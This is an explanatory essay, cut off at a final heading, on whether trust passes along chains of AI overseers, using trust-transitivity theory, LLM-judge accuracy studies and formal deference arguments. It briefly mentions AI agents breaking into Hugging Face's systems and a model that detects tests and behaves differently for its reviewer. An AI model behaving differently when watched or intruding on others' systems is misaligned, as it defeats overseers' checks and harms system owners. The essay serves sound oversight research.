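# Whether Trust Is Transitive Across Chains of Overseers

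## What it means to trust a chain of overseers

An overseer is a person, institution or AI system that checks another and approves or rejects it. Oversight forms a chain when one overseer checks another. For example, people check one AI model, that model checks a second, and the second may check a third. Developers now build such chains largely out of AI models, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, describes "Let AI check AI" as a common safeguard. The people at the top usually have direct evidence only about the first model they check. To ask whether trust is transitive is to ask whether that evidence, together with the later checks, supports trust in the last system in the chain. Computer scientists were already debating the transitivity of trust in the 1990s in connection with cryptography and computer networks.

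### Why developers want AI systems to check AI systems

The plainest reason for a chain of overseers is that there can be too much material for people to read. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. No small team could read all that, so METR had AI models read it, which cost roughly $400,000. Its investigators then had to ask how they could know that one AI's account of the others was true.

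Speed also matters, because an agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to consider one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an AI component that denies or narrows an agent's actions as fast as the agent attempts them, while a responsible person keeps the power to approve. This is a cautious form of delegation, since no approval depends on the component alone. Most of the schemes below go further and let the checking model approve as well.

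In plans for very advanced AI, the main reason for using a chain of overseers is the gap in ability between people and the AI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led an OpenAI team devoted to the problem, wrote in 2023 that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. A chain seems to help because no overseer in it has to judge a system far more capable than itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an early version, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively more capable models help train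 the next. Similarly, in nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

Parts of this are already routine. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, explains that the company automated audits because human audits take time and are hard to validate. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the company's later method, which runs 2,300 sessions for each model under test. An investigator model probes the target in simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores the target's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic publishes system cards with its Claude models, and the alignment assessment in one of them has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment".

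### The inference

A small example will serve throughout. Human auditors (A) examine a reviewer model (B). They might give it several hundred finished pieces of work, plant faults in some of them, and count how many of the faulty ones it lets through. B then examines a new model (C) and approves or rejects it. The auditors do not examine C themselves, because they lack the time or because C's work is too hard for them to judge. When B approves C, someone who wants to use C may argue as follows:

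1. A's trust in B is warranted.
2. B's trust in C is warranted.
3. Therefore, A's trust in C is warranted.

Real arrangements come close to this. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which are themselves a check, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The closest published description of the whole pattern is in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for AI agents that hand tasks to one another. Agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C. A may have no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. The framework therefore has B monitor C and send a signed report to A, while A "monitors B's ability to monitor *C*". *Intelligent AI Delegation* acknowledges that this works only if A can trust B's ability to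 verify, and suggests that a trusted third party certify that ability. A would then need grounds for trusting the certifier, which is another overseer.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Taller than" is transitive, so if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, we know Ann is taller than Cal without comparing them directly. "Is a friend of" is not, since two of Ben's friends may never have met. The argument about A, B and C is attractive because it would spare the auditors a measurement, as "taller than" does.

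Trust is not transitive, and *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives one of several counterexamples. Bob has had excellent service from Carol's garage and recommends it to Alice, who trusts his advice. But Carol has been taking special care over Bob's car because she would like to go out with him. Bob's trust in Carol is justified and his advice is honest, yet Alice gets a worse deal. His evidence showed only how Carol treats him. The same problem can arise with AI, since a model that detects a test may behave differently for the reviewer than it would for anyone else.

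Trust can still pass along a chain even though it isn't transitive in general. Friends of friends are often friends, and good garages often treat everybody well. Jøsang calls trust "only conditionally transitive" in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a tutorial on how online systems derive trust from networks of recommendations. On that view, the three-line argument is invalid as it stands, but an instance of it may become a good argument once somebody supplies and defends the missing premises.

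### Warranted trust and other things called trust

Some writers treat trust as simply transitive. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University teaching slide on computer security, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. The slide does not really conflict with Christianson, because it describes A's exposure to C. If C fails, A suffers, whatever A thinks of C. Christianson calls this relation reliance and accepts that it is transitive. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) finds the same structure in software teams that use AI. When a developer approves one agent's design without reading it line by line and a second agent writes code from it, the developer relies on the first agent through the second agent's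 work.

So the chain automatically creates dependence on C, but not grounds for that dependence. Warranted trust is reliance that the truster's evidence supports, whether or not it turns out well. Auditors who tested B thoroughly had warranted trust even if B later failed, unlike auditors who approved B without proper checks and happened to avoid problems.

Trust can also mean a psychological or behavioural fact, whether or not it is warranted. People often trust without noticing, and an organisation can come to trust a reviewer model simply because nothing has gone wrong lately. For AI systems, the behavioural sense is the only one that researchers can easily measure. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) counts an agent as trusting a partner when it checks the partner's work less, and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model. In its sample, the four most capable model versions stopped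 checking a partner with a good record, while two smaller ones mostly kept checking. Whether such trust is warranted depends on a separate question, which is whether the agent's checking matches its partner's actual reliability.

On this account, "B trusts C" in premise 2 can mean that B approved C and checked no further, which doesn't require a reviewer model to have attitudes. B's trust is warranted if the results of its checks support the approval. Christianson similarly allows readers who dislike ascribing beliefs to automata to read "believes" as "is authorised to act as if".

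Warrant also depends on whose evidence is considered. Premise 2 concerns the results B obtained, but the auditors typically see only a verdict, and they may have evidence that B lacks. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects to any account of trust on which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent or even knowledge. In Christianson's later version of the objection, Bob decides to trust Rob, whom Alice believes to be an attacker. If trust passed automatically, Alice would trust Rob despite having reason to fear him. Warrant doesn't pass automatically either, since auditors who have already caught C tampering with a test cannot disregard that because B approved C.

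Even for premise 1, the evidence is usually partial. In 2025 Anthropic tested its auditing agents on models with implanted flaws. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent won a game of uncovering a hidden goal 42% of the time, and another found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Those agents are old by now, but the form of the evidence is typical. A score of 7 in 10 supports some trust in the flaws the agent finds, but much less trust that a model has no flaws when the agent finds none.

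### Estimating reliability and deciding to depend

Jøsang distinguishes two more senses of "trust" that are easy to confuse in arguments about AI oversight. Reliability trust, in a definition he takes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, is the subjective probability with which one party expects another to perform an action on which the first party's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on something in a given situation, even though the outcome may be bad.

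His illustration is an old, worn rope. In a fire drill, participants are asked to lower themselves with it from a third-floor window, and a sensible person refuses. In a real fire, with no other way out, the same person uses it. The rope is no stronger than before and the estimate of its strength has not moved. Only the alternatives have. If survival is all that counts, it makes sense to use the rope when

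*p* > *s*,

where *p* is the probability of surviving with the rope and *s* the probability of surviving without it. Suppose *p* is 0.9. In the drill *s* is practically 1, so the rope stays on its hook. In the fire *s* may be 0.2, and 0.9 is far better. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

The case for handing safety work to AI systems sometimes relies on *s*. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". That may be true, and it may be a reason to use C, but it is not evidence that C is sound. A developer with a close rival can reasonably accept a model that it would have rejected under less pressure, but the auditors' estimate of C should be the same in both cases. The three-line argument is about that estimate, so anyone who defends its conclusion by pointing to the lack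 of alternatives has switched from reliability trust to decision trust.

### Vouching and passing on

Chains also differ in what the parties pass along. In a relay chain, each party passes on the same claim. Christianson describes an example from cryptography, where a public key is data that lets strangers check a person's digital signature. Edwina wants George's key. She asks one authority, which asks a second, which gets the key from a third. The claim "this is George's key" should reach Edwina unchanged, and the danger is that someone along the way alters or invents it.

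In a certification chain, each party vouches for the next, so the claim changes at every link. The auditors find that B judges models well, and B finds that C is sound. B can make a new mistake about C without distorting anything the auditors told it. AI oversight is mostly of this kind. Transformer compares the way models may pass on their blind spots to the telephone game, in which a whispered message changes from ear to ear. The comparison accounts for errors that build up as a message is passed along, but not for new mistakes, which can occur even when the message is passed on accurately.

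However, AI overseers do pass verdicts back up the chain, and in that direction the chain works as a relay. The signed report in *Intelligent AI Delegation* might give a sub-task a quality score of 0.87. B may forward such a score unchanged, or use it to form its own judgement and send that instead. Jøsang considers the same choice in a case where Bob knows no mechanic himself but has a recommendation from Claire. He thinks it is better for Alice to receive Claire's recommendation unaltered, since Bob's derived opinion can create problems. Even an unaltered score can mislead, though. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), which deals with agents that work across company boundaries, argues that a trust score formed under one organisation's norms may not hold for a recipient with different ones.

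### Whether, how much, and for what

Whether trust passes along a chain of overseers can mean several things, including whether B's approval gives the auditors any reason to trust C, and how much reason it gives them. Showing that the approval counts for something does not show that it counts for much. Suppose the auditors put the chance that C is sound at 60% before the review and at 65% after B approves it. Some trust has passed, but hardly enough to put C in charge of anything important.

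Trust may also not carry over from one task to another. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) describes lending a car to a friend because he had a driving licence, which he had got in a quiet suburb. The friend drove the car the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. The licence was good evidence only of how he drove in the suburbs. Auditors who tested B on short programs are in much the same position when B approves C for months of independent research. B's job also differs in kind from C's. Trusting B to judge who does a task well is referral trust, while trusting C to do it well is functional trust. For some tasks, even the overseers at the top of the chain have no standard test. The alignment researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to handle safety research on its own, and of no consensus on what would be good enough.

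## Write out what each overseer is trusted to do

Many arguments for a chain of overseers fail because the word "trust" changes its meaning from one link to the next. Writing down what the truster trusts the other party to do at each link makes this change visible. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob with child care, and Bob trusts Eric with car repairs. It doesn't follow that Alice trusts Eric with her child, or even with her car. The inference seems valid only if we leave out the tasks and say that Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Eric.

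People can make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a company's staff have used a reviewer model for a year to summarise incident reports and have found the summaries accurate. The reviewer then approves a new coding agent. Someone might say "we trust the reviewer, and the reviewer has approved the agent", but accurate summaries are no evidence that the reviewer can judge code.

### Recommending a mechanic and being one

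The meaning of trust can change between links even when every link concerns the same subject. In another of Jøsang's examples, Alice needs her car serviced and asks Bob, who has often shown her that he knows about cars, to suggest a mechanic. Bob suggests Eric, who has repaired Bob's own car well several times. Alice has referral trust in Bob: she trusts him to know of a good mechanic and to give his honest opinion. Bob has functional trust in Eric: he trusts Eric to do the repairs. Bob may be unable to repair cars himself, and Eric may be unable to recommend other mechanics, but Alice doesn't need either of them to do so.

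Jøsang calls trust direct when it comes from the truster's own experience. Alice's trust in Bob and Bob's trust in Eric are both direct. Alice's resulting functional trust in Eric is indirect because she has never seen him work.

For a chain to yield functional trust in the party at the end, Jøsang requires two things:

1. The last link must be functional trust, and every earlier link must be referral trust.
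2. The scope of the last link must fall within the scope of every earlier link.

Jøsang and Pope (2005), in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, had already set out requirements of this kind for whole networks of trust. The second criterion allows a chain to narrow but not to widen. Changing wheels is part of being a good mechanic, so if Alice trusts Bob to recommend mechanics and Bob trusts Eric to change wheels, Alice can trust Eric to change her wheels. If Bob has only ever shown that he can spot a good wheel-changer, his word on who should rebuild an engine gives her much less. For the example chain, let *S*₁ be the set of tasks on which the auditors trust B's judgement and *S*₂ the set of tasks for which B trusts C. The criterion is then

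*S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁,

which means that every task in *S*₂ is also in *S*₁.

The first criterion matters most when a model changes jobs. Suppose B tests C as a programmer and approves it, and a developer then uses C to check a fourth model, D. B's trust in C is functional, and on Jøsang's account a chain ends at the first functional link. B's approval therefore gives the auditors no reason to accept C's verdict on D. They need separate evidence that C is a good judge, which Jøsang would have them record as a separate link between B and C. In nested scalable oversight, models change jobs in this way at every step, because the model that has just passed a check does the next one. A developer using such a scheme has to test each model's conduct and, separately, its judgement of other models.

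Jøsang's scheme makes a simplification that is questionable in longer chains. If Bob knows no mechanic but knows Claire, who does, then Alice trusts Bob to recommend someone who can recommend a mechanic. The description grows with each extra person, so Jøsang folds all these skills into a single "referral" version of the scope. This keeps the notation short, but it assumes that a good judge of mechanics is also a good judge of people who judge mechanics. Auditors would test the two skills differently. They can plant faults in programs to find out whether a model can spot them, but to find out whether it can spot poor reviewers, they have to give it some reviewers that miss faults.

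### When the tasks only partly overlap

Real tasks rarely match as neatly as wheels and cars. In *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things*, Lin and Dong (2017) handle partial matches by breaking each task into characteristics. They study connected devices that find and use one another's services through something like a social network. In their example, Alice wants live traffic information for a route, and Bob says his smartphone can provide it. His phone has never done this for her, but it has supplied location data and images, which the new task requires. Alice can therefore use those earlier tasks to estimate how far to trust the phone with this one, which she couldn't do if the system treated every task as indivisible.

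Lin and Dong keep recommending apart from doing, as Jøsang does, and set a minimum level of trust for each. They then offer two rules for a chain whose links concern different tasks. Let *T* be the set of characteristics of the task for which someone wants to trust the last party. Under the conservative rule, trust passes only if

*T* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂,

so that both links cover every characteristic. If the auditors have tested B's judgement of Python and SQL, and B has tested C on SQL and JavaScript, the conclusion covers SQL alone.

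The aggressive rule combines separate chains that end at the same party. One reviewer might vouch for the correctness of C's code and another for its security. If each reviewer's chain is valid for its own characteristic, the rule lets the auditors trust C to write code that is both correct and secure. In symbols, the rule requires *T* ⊆ *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂, where *S*₁ and *S*₂ now stand for what each chain covers. Lin and Dong point out that this rule finds more candidates for a task, though the search takes more work.

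For a device that reports traffic, the aggressive rule may be good enough. But it assumes that an agent trusted on each characteristic of a task can be trusted with the whole task, which is risky with an AI agent. C might write correct code in one test and obey security rules in another, yet break a security rule when that is the quickest way to make the code work. Neither reviewer would have seen the conflict. Auditors who want to combine two partial approvals should also have someone test the combined task.

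### The attempted proof of transitivity

Even when the tasks match, trust does not automatically pass along the chain. Christianson and Harbison argued in 1997 that proofs of automatic transitivity usually depend on logical assumptions that nobody should want to accept. In his later paper, Christianson builds such a proof to show where it fails. He starts with a deliberately minimal definition, in which Alice trusts Bob about a statement X if she believes X whenever she believes that Bob says X. He then strengthens her trust by splitting it into trust in Bob's competence, which means she believes whatever she thinks he believes, and trust in his honesty, which means she thinks he believes whatever he says.

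Now suppose that Alice trusts Bob in both ways, that Bob trusts Carol about X, and that Alice hears Carol say X. The proof tries to show that Alice should believe X:

1. Alice believes that Carol says X.
2. If Bob knew what Alice knows, he would also believe that Carol says X.
3. Bob trusts Carol about X, so he would then believe X.
4. Alice trusts Bob's competence, so she should believe X too.

Christianson noticed a warning sign: the proof never uses Bob's honesty, so it would work just as well if Bob were a liar. The mistake is in step 2. Bob's trust in Carol concerns what Carol says to Bob, so Alice can't work out what Bob would believe from what Carol said to Alice.

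In his counterexample, adapted from the 1997 paper, Carol holds a back-up copy of the key to Bob's online accounts and data. While Bob is offline, she learns that her own system is about to shut down for good. She could broadcast the key, so that Bob keeps his access, or destroy it, so that nobody else can use it. Bob's security policy specifies which matters more, and he trusts Carol to follow it. Alice doesn't know the policy. Carol gives Alice a message for Bob, saying that his key is a certain long number. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. If Alice reasons as in the proof, she will believe that the number is Bob's key.

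All the trust in this story is well placed. Bob was right to trust Carol, who did what he wanted. Alice was right to trust Bob, who told her nothing, and therefore nothing false. She would still end up with a false belief, because she understood Carol's words differently than Bob did.

The same problem can arise in AI oversight without secret codes. Suppose B and C have worked together under a convention that "all tests passed" leaves out tests that B has told C to skip. B is right to rely on C's reports, but an auditor who reads one and knows that B relies on them may conclude that C ran every test. Christianson fixes this by restricting the definition to what one party says to another, and lets Alice add further assumptions if she has grounds for them. For example, Alice might assume that Carol also tells her anything Carol announces publicly. For the auditors, that would mean requiring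 C to report to everyone in the same defined terms.

Christianson also describes what happens when a system's designers assume trust is transitive. The authorities through which Edwina sought George's key form a tree, and her request had to go up one branch and down another, so higher authorities must trust lower ones as well as the reverse. If this two-way trust is also transitive, every user has to trust every authority in the tree. Likewise, if a company's AI agents all accepted one another's approvals, its people would have to trust even the worst reviewer among them.

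### Why reliance passes along when trust does not

Reliance is transitive because it depends on how the world is arranged, not on what anyone believes. In an example from *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a blog post by the philosopher Mark Alfano, an airline passenger relies on the pilot and therefore on the ground crew. If the crew leave a bolt loose, she is in danger whether or not she has ever thought about them.

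Trust depends on what the truster believes and on the evidence for it. The passenger may trust the pilot and have no view about the crew, or she may have read something alarming about them. Christianson adds that a person can trust a party under one name and not under another, without realising that both names refer to the same party. Auditors might reject a model in one test and then unknowingly rely on it by trusting a commercial reviewing product that runs on it.

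Reliance and trust can also occur separately within a single link. In Christianson's example, Alice needs a security certificate for her software, and only Bob has the authority to issue it. Bob relies on Carol to run the required tests, so Alice relies on them both. But the tests are public, so if Alice has the skill, she can run them herself to check whether Bob acted correctly, rather than take his word for it. She may also trust Bob with a job she could do herself, in which case she doesn't rely on him.

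A diagram showing which model checks which is a record of reliance. Auditors can use it to see whose failure would hurt them, and it belongs in any safety case (a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough to use). But it supports a claim that trust is warranted only if each arrow has evidence attached.

### When trust does transfer

Alfano is more sympathetic to transitivity than Christianson is. He accepts that people often trust someone who trusts a person they distrust, but in the blog post he argues that trust is then not working as it should. If I tell you my secrets, and you tell yours to a sibling I distrust, I will become more careful about what I tell you. On this view, transitivity is a standard that a group should try to meet, and failing to meet it is a reason to repair something.

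Alfano, in *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, develops the idea for small groups, typically three to fifteen people, and admits that few of them live up to the ideal. For larger groups, where people can't all know one another, he describes a weaker relation called vicarious trust. X trusts Y vicariously through M if X trusts M in some field, M trusts Y in that field, and X trusts M's judgement about who is trustworthy in it. Jøsang calls the last condition referral trust. Alfano also proposes a test, whether X would still trust Y after getting to know Y directly. If not, X may also begin to doubt M. Auditors can apply this test by examining a few of the models that B has approved. A bad one would count against C's approval and also against B.

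Alfano concludes that transitivity gives a person a reason to extend trust, though other reasons can outweigh it. Part of his argument is that a sensible person who wishes you well is unlikely to recommend someone they expect to betray you. This is hard to apply to AI overseers, because it assumes the goodwill that the auditors are trying to establish. The other part is that people who are good at something tend to be better than average at judging others who do it, as pianists are at judging pianists. If that holds for AI models, the auditors have some reason to expect a model that programs well to review programs well.

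Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, make this connection an explicit premise. They treat trust as always relative to a task, τ, and call the task of evaluating others at τ eval(τ). Suppose John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to do the same. John can extend his trust to Peter if he believes that someone as good as Mary at τ is equally good at eval(τ). They call this step reasonable but not necessary when John trusts Mary with the same task that she trusts Peter with. It can fail badly when the tasks differ. For example, mechanics may frequently swindle an excellent doctor, so her trust in a mechanic isn't a good reason to take your car to him.

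Their account adds several conditions that are easy to miss when we say only that an overseer "approves" something. One is the threshold for trust. Mary trusts Peter when her estimate of him passes some level, and John needs to think that level is high enough. If B's threshold for C is lower than the auditors' would have been, B's approval means less than the auditors suppose.

Willingness also matters. Even if Peter is equally able to do the work for anyone, he may work hard for Mary because she is his friend, as Christianson's garage owner took special care over Bob's car. Falcone and Castelfranchi think trust transfers more safely when the motive is general. For example, if Peter organises meetings for money, John can pay him too.

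Mary might also delegate only parts of the task, giving registration to Peter and fundraising to a colleague, and step in whenever one of them falls short. If the meeting goes well, John can't infer that either helper would do well without her. In many AI systems, one agent similarly assigns work to others and corrects it. Good results from the whole system are weak evidence of how well one of those agents would do if someone later used it alone.

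Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise Jøsang for considering only whether a recommender is sincere, when a sincere recommender may still be a poor judge. The criticism applies to some of his formal work, in which disbelief in a recommender means expecting the opposite of that recommender's real opinion. It applies less to the mechanic example, where Bob must both know of a good mechanic and speak honestly. The two accounts agree on the practical advice that someone has to show that B can judge, and that evidence that B can do the work is only a substitute for showing this.

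### Whether models that do a task well also judge it well

For AI models, researchers can measure how good that substitute is. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compares accuracy at answering with accuracy at judging in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Across models, the two correlate strongly. The correlation coefficient is 0.795 on a set of mathematics problems, 0.708 on a broad test of knowledge and 0.899 on programming tasks (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). If people choosing a reviewer know only how well each model does the task, they should therefore usually choose the model that does it best.

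This doesn't show that a model judges well wherever it performs well. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, looked at individual questions. They had eleven models answer 100 sampled questions from each of 21 tasks, then judge the answers of three generally weaker models. For each question, they knew whether the judge had answered it correctly, whether the answer being judged was correct, and whether the verdict was right.

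Lin, Wei and colleagues found that the link between answering questions and judging answers was generally weak once they allowed for whether the answers being judged were correct. Before that adjustment, the two skills again seemed to go together. On a hard multiple-choice exam, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a judging score of about 91 out of 100 on questions it had answered correctly and about 35 on the others. (The score, called F1, is high when a judge approves most of the correct answers and few wrong ones.) But most judges did better when the answer they were judging was correct, even on questions they had got wrong themselves. A judge that tends to approve answers will look skilled wherever most of the answers are right.

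Averaged over all the tasks, the share of answers a judge approved exceeded the share that were correct by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge. For an overseer, approving wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones, because it lets faulty work through. *S2J* (2025), which studies models trained to score other models' answers, also reports that these models often misjudge problems they can solve.

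Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what a checker adds. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and defined

gain = (share of approved answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

If C is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers that B approves are right, B's gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from this than weaker ones. Better solvers were generally more accurate checkers, but their miss rate went up when they checked themselves or models from the same family, and fell slightly when they checked other families. Overall accuracy can therefore improve while the miss rate, which matters most to someone relying on an approval, gets worse.

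As a remedy, Lin, Wei and colleagues also had each judge use its own answer to the question as a reference, and the correlation between how well judges answered and how well they judged rose by 0.35 on average. This makes a judge's skill easier to predict from how well it answers, but it also ties the judge to the limits of its own ability. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models that limit for questions with a single right answer, where the judge has no marking guide or outside evidence. In this model, the judge works out its own answer and approves the given answer if the two match.

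Suppose that each question has *k* possible answers, that B answers correctly with probability *c*, and that B's mistakes are spread evenly over the other options. B then approves a correct answer with probability *c* and a given wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). With four options and *c* = 0.7, B approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its approval is informative. If the questions become so hard that B can only guess, *c* falls to 0.25 and B approves correct and wrong answers equally often, so its approval gives the auditors no information about whether an answer is correct.

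This is discouraging for chains that climb towards stronger models, because B's approval would lose its value as C's work moves beyond what B could do. The calculation doesn't cover a reviewer that can use other evidence, such as the results of running a program, and auditors have good reason to provide it. It also doesn't fully describe real judges. If mistakes were spread evenly, a judge that only compares answers would approve fewer answers than are correct, as long as the answers it judges beat random guessing. Lin, Wei and colleagues found that their judges approved more answers than were correct, so those judges either did more than compare answers or shared mistakes with the models they judged.

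The models in the 2025 studies are old, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. The problems also had known answers, which much of the work in advanced AI research lacks. Lin, Wei and colleagues mostly had stronger models judge weaker ones, whereas nested oversight needs weaker models to judge stronger ones. The results still support the rule that skill at a task is a good reason to shortlist a model as a reviewer, but that the auditors should record referral trust only after they have tested its judgement.

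### A table for the example chain

We can now list the auditors, the reviewer B and the new model C in a table. Suppose the auditors tested B on short programs, and B then approved C for months of independent research.

| Link | Scope | Kind of trust | Evidence held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors (A) to reviewer (B) | Finding faults in short, finished programs | Referral, direct | B's miss rate on several hundred programs, some with planted faults |
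| Reviewer (B) to new model (C) | Carrying out months of independent research | Functional, direct | Results of B's tests of C, of which the auditors see only the verdict |
| Auditors (A) to new model (C), as the conclusion | At most, the short programs that C writes in the course of its research | Functional, indirect | B's verdict and B's miss rate on short programs, with no evidence about B's judgement of research |

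The kinds of trust are in the right order, so the chain meets Jøsang's first criterion. It fails the second, because research is a much wider task than writing short programs. The auditors could narrow the conclusion and use C only for short programs. Or they could widen the first link by giving B the full records of long research projects, some with planted faults, and counting how many of the faulty ones it approves. More tests on short programs would make their estimate of B's miss rate more precise, but they still wouldn't cover C's research.

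## Check whether the conditions for full transfer hold

Trust can pass along a chain without loss if each party adopts the next party's probabilities as its own, or if each party proves that whatever the next party proves is true. Both conditions are hard to meet, and anyone who claims that trust passes in full down a particular chain of overseers has to show that the chain meets one of them.

### Adopting another party's probabilities

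When a weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, most of us adopt that probability as our own. Van Fraassen (1995) defends a similar deference to one's own future opinions, a principle he calls Reflection. If you know you will be 70% sure of something tomorrow, you should be 70% sure of it today. His critics mostly replied with cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Auditors are in a similar position if they expect C's output to manipulate B.

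Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, state Reflection for experts in general. Write A(*X*) for the probability that the auditors give to a statement *X*, and B = *p* for the supposition that B's opinions, taken all together, are *p*. The auditors defer completely to B if, for every *X* and every *p* that B might hold,

A(*X* | B = *p*) = *p*(*X*),

where the bar means "given that". The words "every *X*" matter here, because they include statements about C, such as how often C's approvals are right.

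The definition has the auditors suppose all of B's opinions at once. They could instead suppose only B's probability for one statement at a time. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, explains the difference with an example from Haim Gaifman. The world is in state 1, 2 or 3, and an expert divides its probability equally between the true state and the next one (state 1 follows state 3). Someone who thinks the three states equally likely can defer to this expert one statement at a time. If she learns only that the expert gives "1 or 2" a probability of 50%, she can infer that the state is 2 or 3, so her own probability for "1 or 2" is also 50%. But if she learns all the expert's opinions, she can work out the true state and be certain of it, while the expert gives it only 50%. Gallow proves that the two definitions differ only in cycles like this one, and that adding an unrelated coin toss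 to the description removes the difference. For practical purposes they are the same if the deference covers every statement.

### Why complete deference passes along a chain

Suppose that the auditors defer completely to B and are certain that B defers completely to C. They then defer completely to C as well. To show this, we suppose that C's opinions are *q* and work out the auditors' probability for any statement *X*:

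1. The auditors may not know B's opinions, so they average over the possibilities: A(*X* | C = *q*) = Σ A(B = *p* | C = *q*) × A(*X* | B = *p* and C = *q*), where the sum runs over every *p* that B might hold.
2. The auditors defer to B about everything, including *X* and C's opinions together. So A(*X* | B = *p* and C = *q*) = *p*(*X* | C = *q*).
3. The auditors are certain that B defers to C, so *p*(*X* | C = *q*) = *q*(*X*) for every *p* in the sum.
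4. Every term is therefore *q*(*X*) multiplied by a weight, and the weights add up to 1. So A(*X* | C = *q*) = *q*(*X*).

For example, suppose C is 90% sure that a program is sound. The auditors don't know whether B thought well or badly of the program beforehand, but either way B would move to 90% on learning C's opinion. The auditors' own estimate is an average over these two cases, so it is 90% however they weight them. The same argument works for longer chains. If the auditors are also certain that C defers completely to a fourth model, they defer to that model too.

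### When deference covers only one question

The argument fails if the auditors defer to B only about the question at hand. Suppose B hasn't yet consulted C about a program and gives it a 50% chance of being sound. The auditors know this and accept B's figure. B thinks C is a perfect judge of programs, so B would move to 100% if C approved the program and to 0% if C rejected it. The auditors think C approves and rejects at random.

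| Possible outcome | B's probability | Auditors' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The program is sound and C approves it | 50% | 25% |
| The program is sound and C rejects it | 0% | 25% |
| The program is faulty and C approves it | 0% | 25% |
| The program is faulty and C rejects it | 50% | 25% |

The program has a 50% chance of being sound in both columns, so the auditors agree with B on the only question on which they defer to B. B also defers to C on that question, and the auditors know this. Yet if C approves the program, B becomes certain that it is sound, while the auditors stay at 50%.

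The disagreement matters when someone has to decide whether to release a program. If releasing a sound program is worth 1 and releasing a faulty one is worth −2, B expects an average gain of 0.5 from releasing the program only when C approves it. The auditors expect an average loss of 0.25 from the same policy and would rather release nothing.

The argument fails at step 2, which needs the auditors to accept B's probability that the program is sound *and* C approves it. That probability is partly an opinion about C. In terms of the mechanic example, the auditors trust B's view of the car but lack referral trust in its view of mechanics. They could repair the argument by getting evidence about B's judgement of C. They could also have B consult C before giving a figure. B would then report 100% or 0%, and the auditors could no longer accept B's figure while thinking that C guesses.

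### Deferring to an overseer that is unsure of itself

Complete deference also requires B to be certain of its own probabilities. Suppose *p* gives only 70% to the statement "B's opinions are *p*". Auditors who assume that B's opinions are *p* must give that statement 100%, so they can't match *p*. Dorst and colleagues call an expert who lacks this certainty "modest". They argue that we can defer to modest experts, so Reflection is too demanding.

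In one of their examples, adapted here to programs, the auditors think a program is as likely to be sound as faulty. If it is sound, B is 90% sure it is sound, and if it is faulty, B is 80% sure it is faulty. B is modest, because it isn't certain which of these two sets of opinions it has. If the auditors learned that B was 90% sure the program was sound, they would become certain it was, so they don't match B's probabilities. But B is closer to the truth than they are in either case, so they would gladly let B decide.

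Under an earlier repair to Reflection, you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show this rule is too weak. If B always gave 80% to the wrong answer, auditors who began at 50% could follow the rule exactly while knowing B was wrong. Dorst and colleagues instead propose that you defer to an expert when, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities to choose as by picking any option yourself.

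Deference in this sense also passes along a chain in full. Suppose that, in any given decision, B can either follow C's advice or take some fixed option. If the auditors are certain that B defers to C, they know that B is content to follow C. Because they defer to B, they expect to do at least as well by B's choice as by the fixed option, so they expect to do at least as well by following C. This holds for every decision and every fixed option, so the auditors defer to C.

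The argument requires the auditors to let B decide whether to follow C. If they defer to B only on decisions whose outcome depends only on the program, they haven't let B make this one, because the result of following C also depends on what C advises. This is the same gap as in the table, so allowing for modesty doesn't remove it.

### Trust by proof

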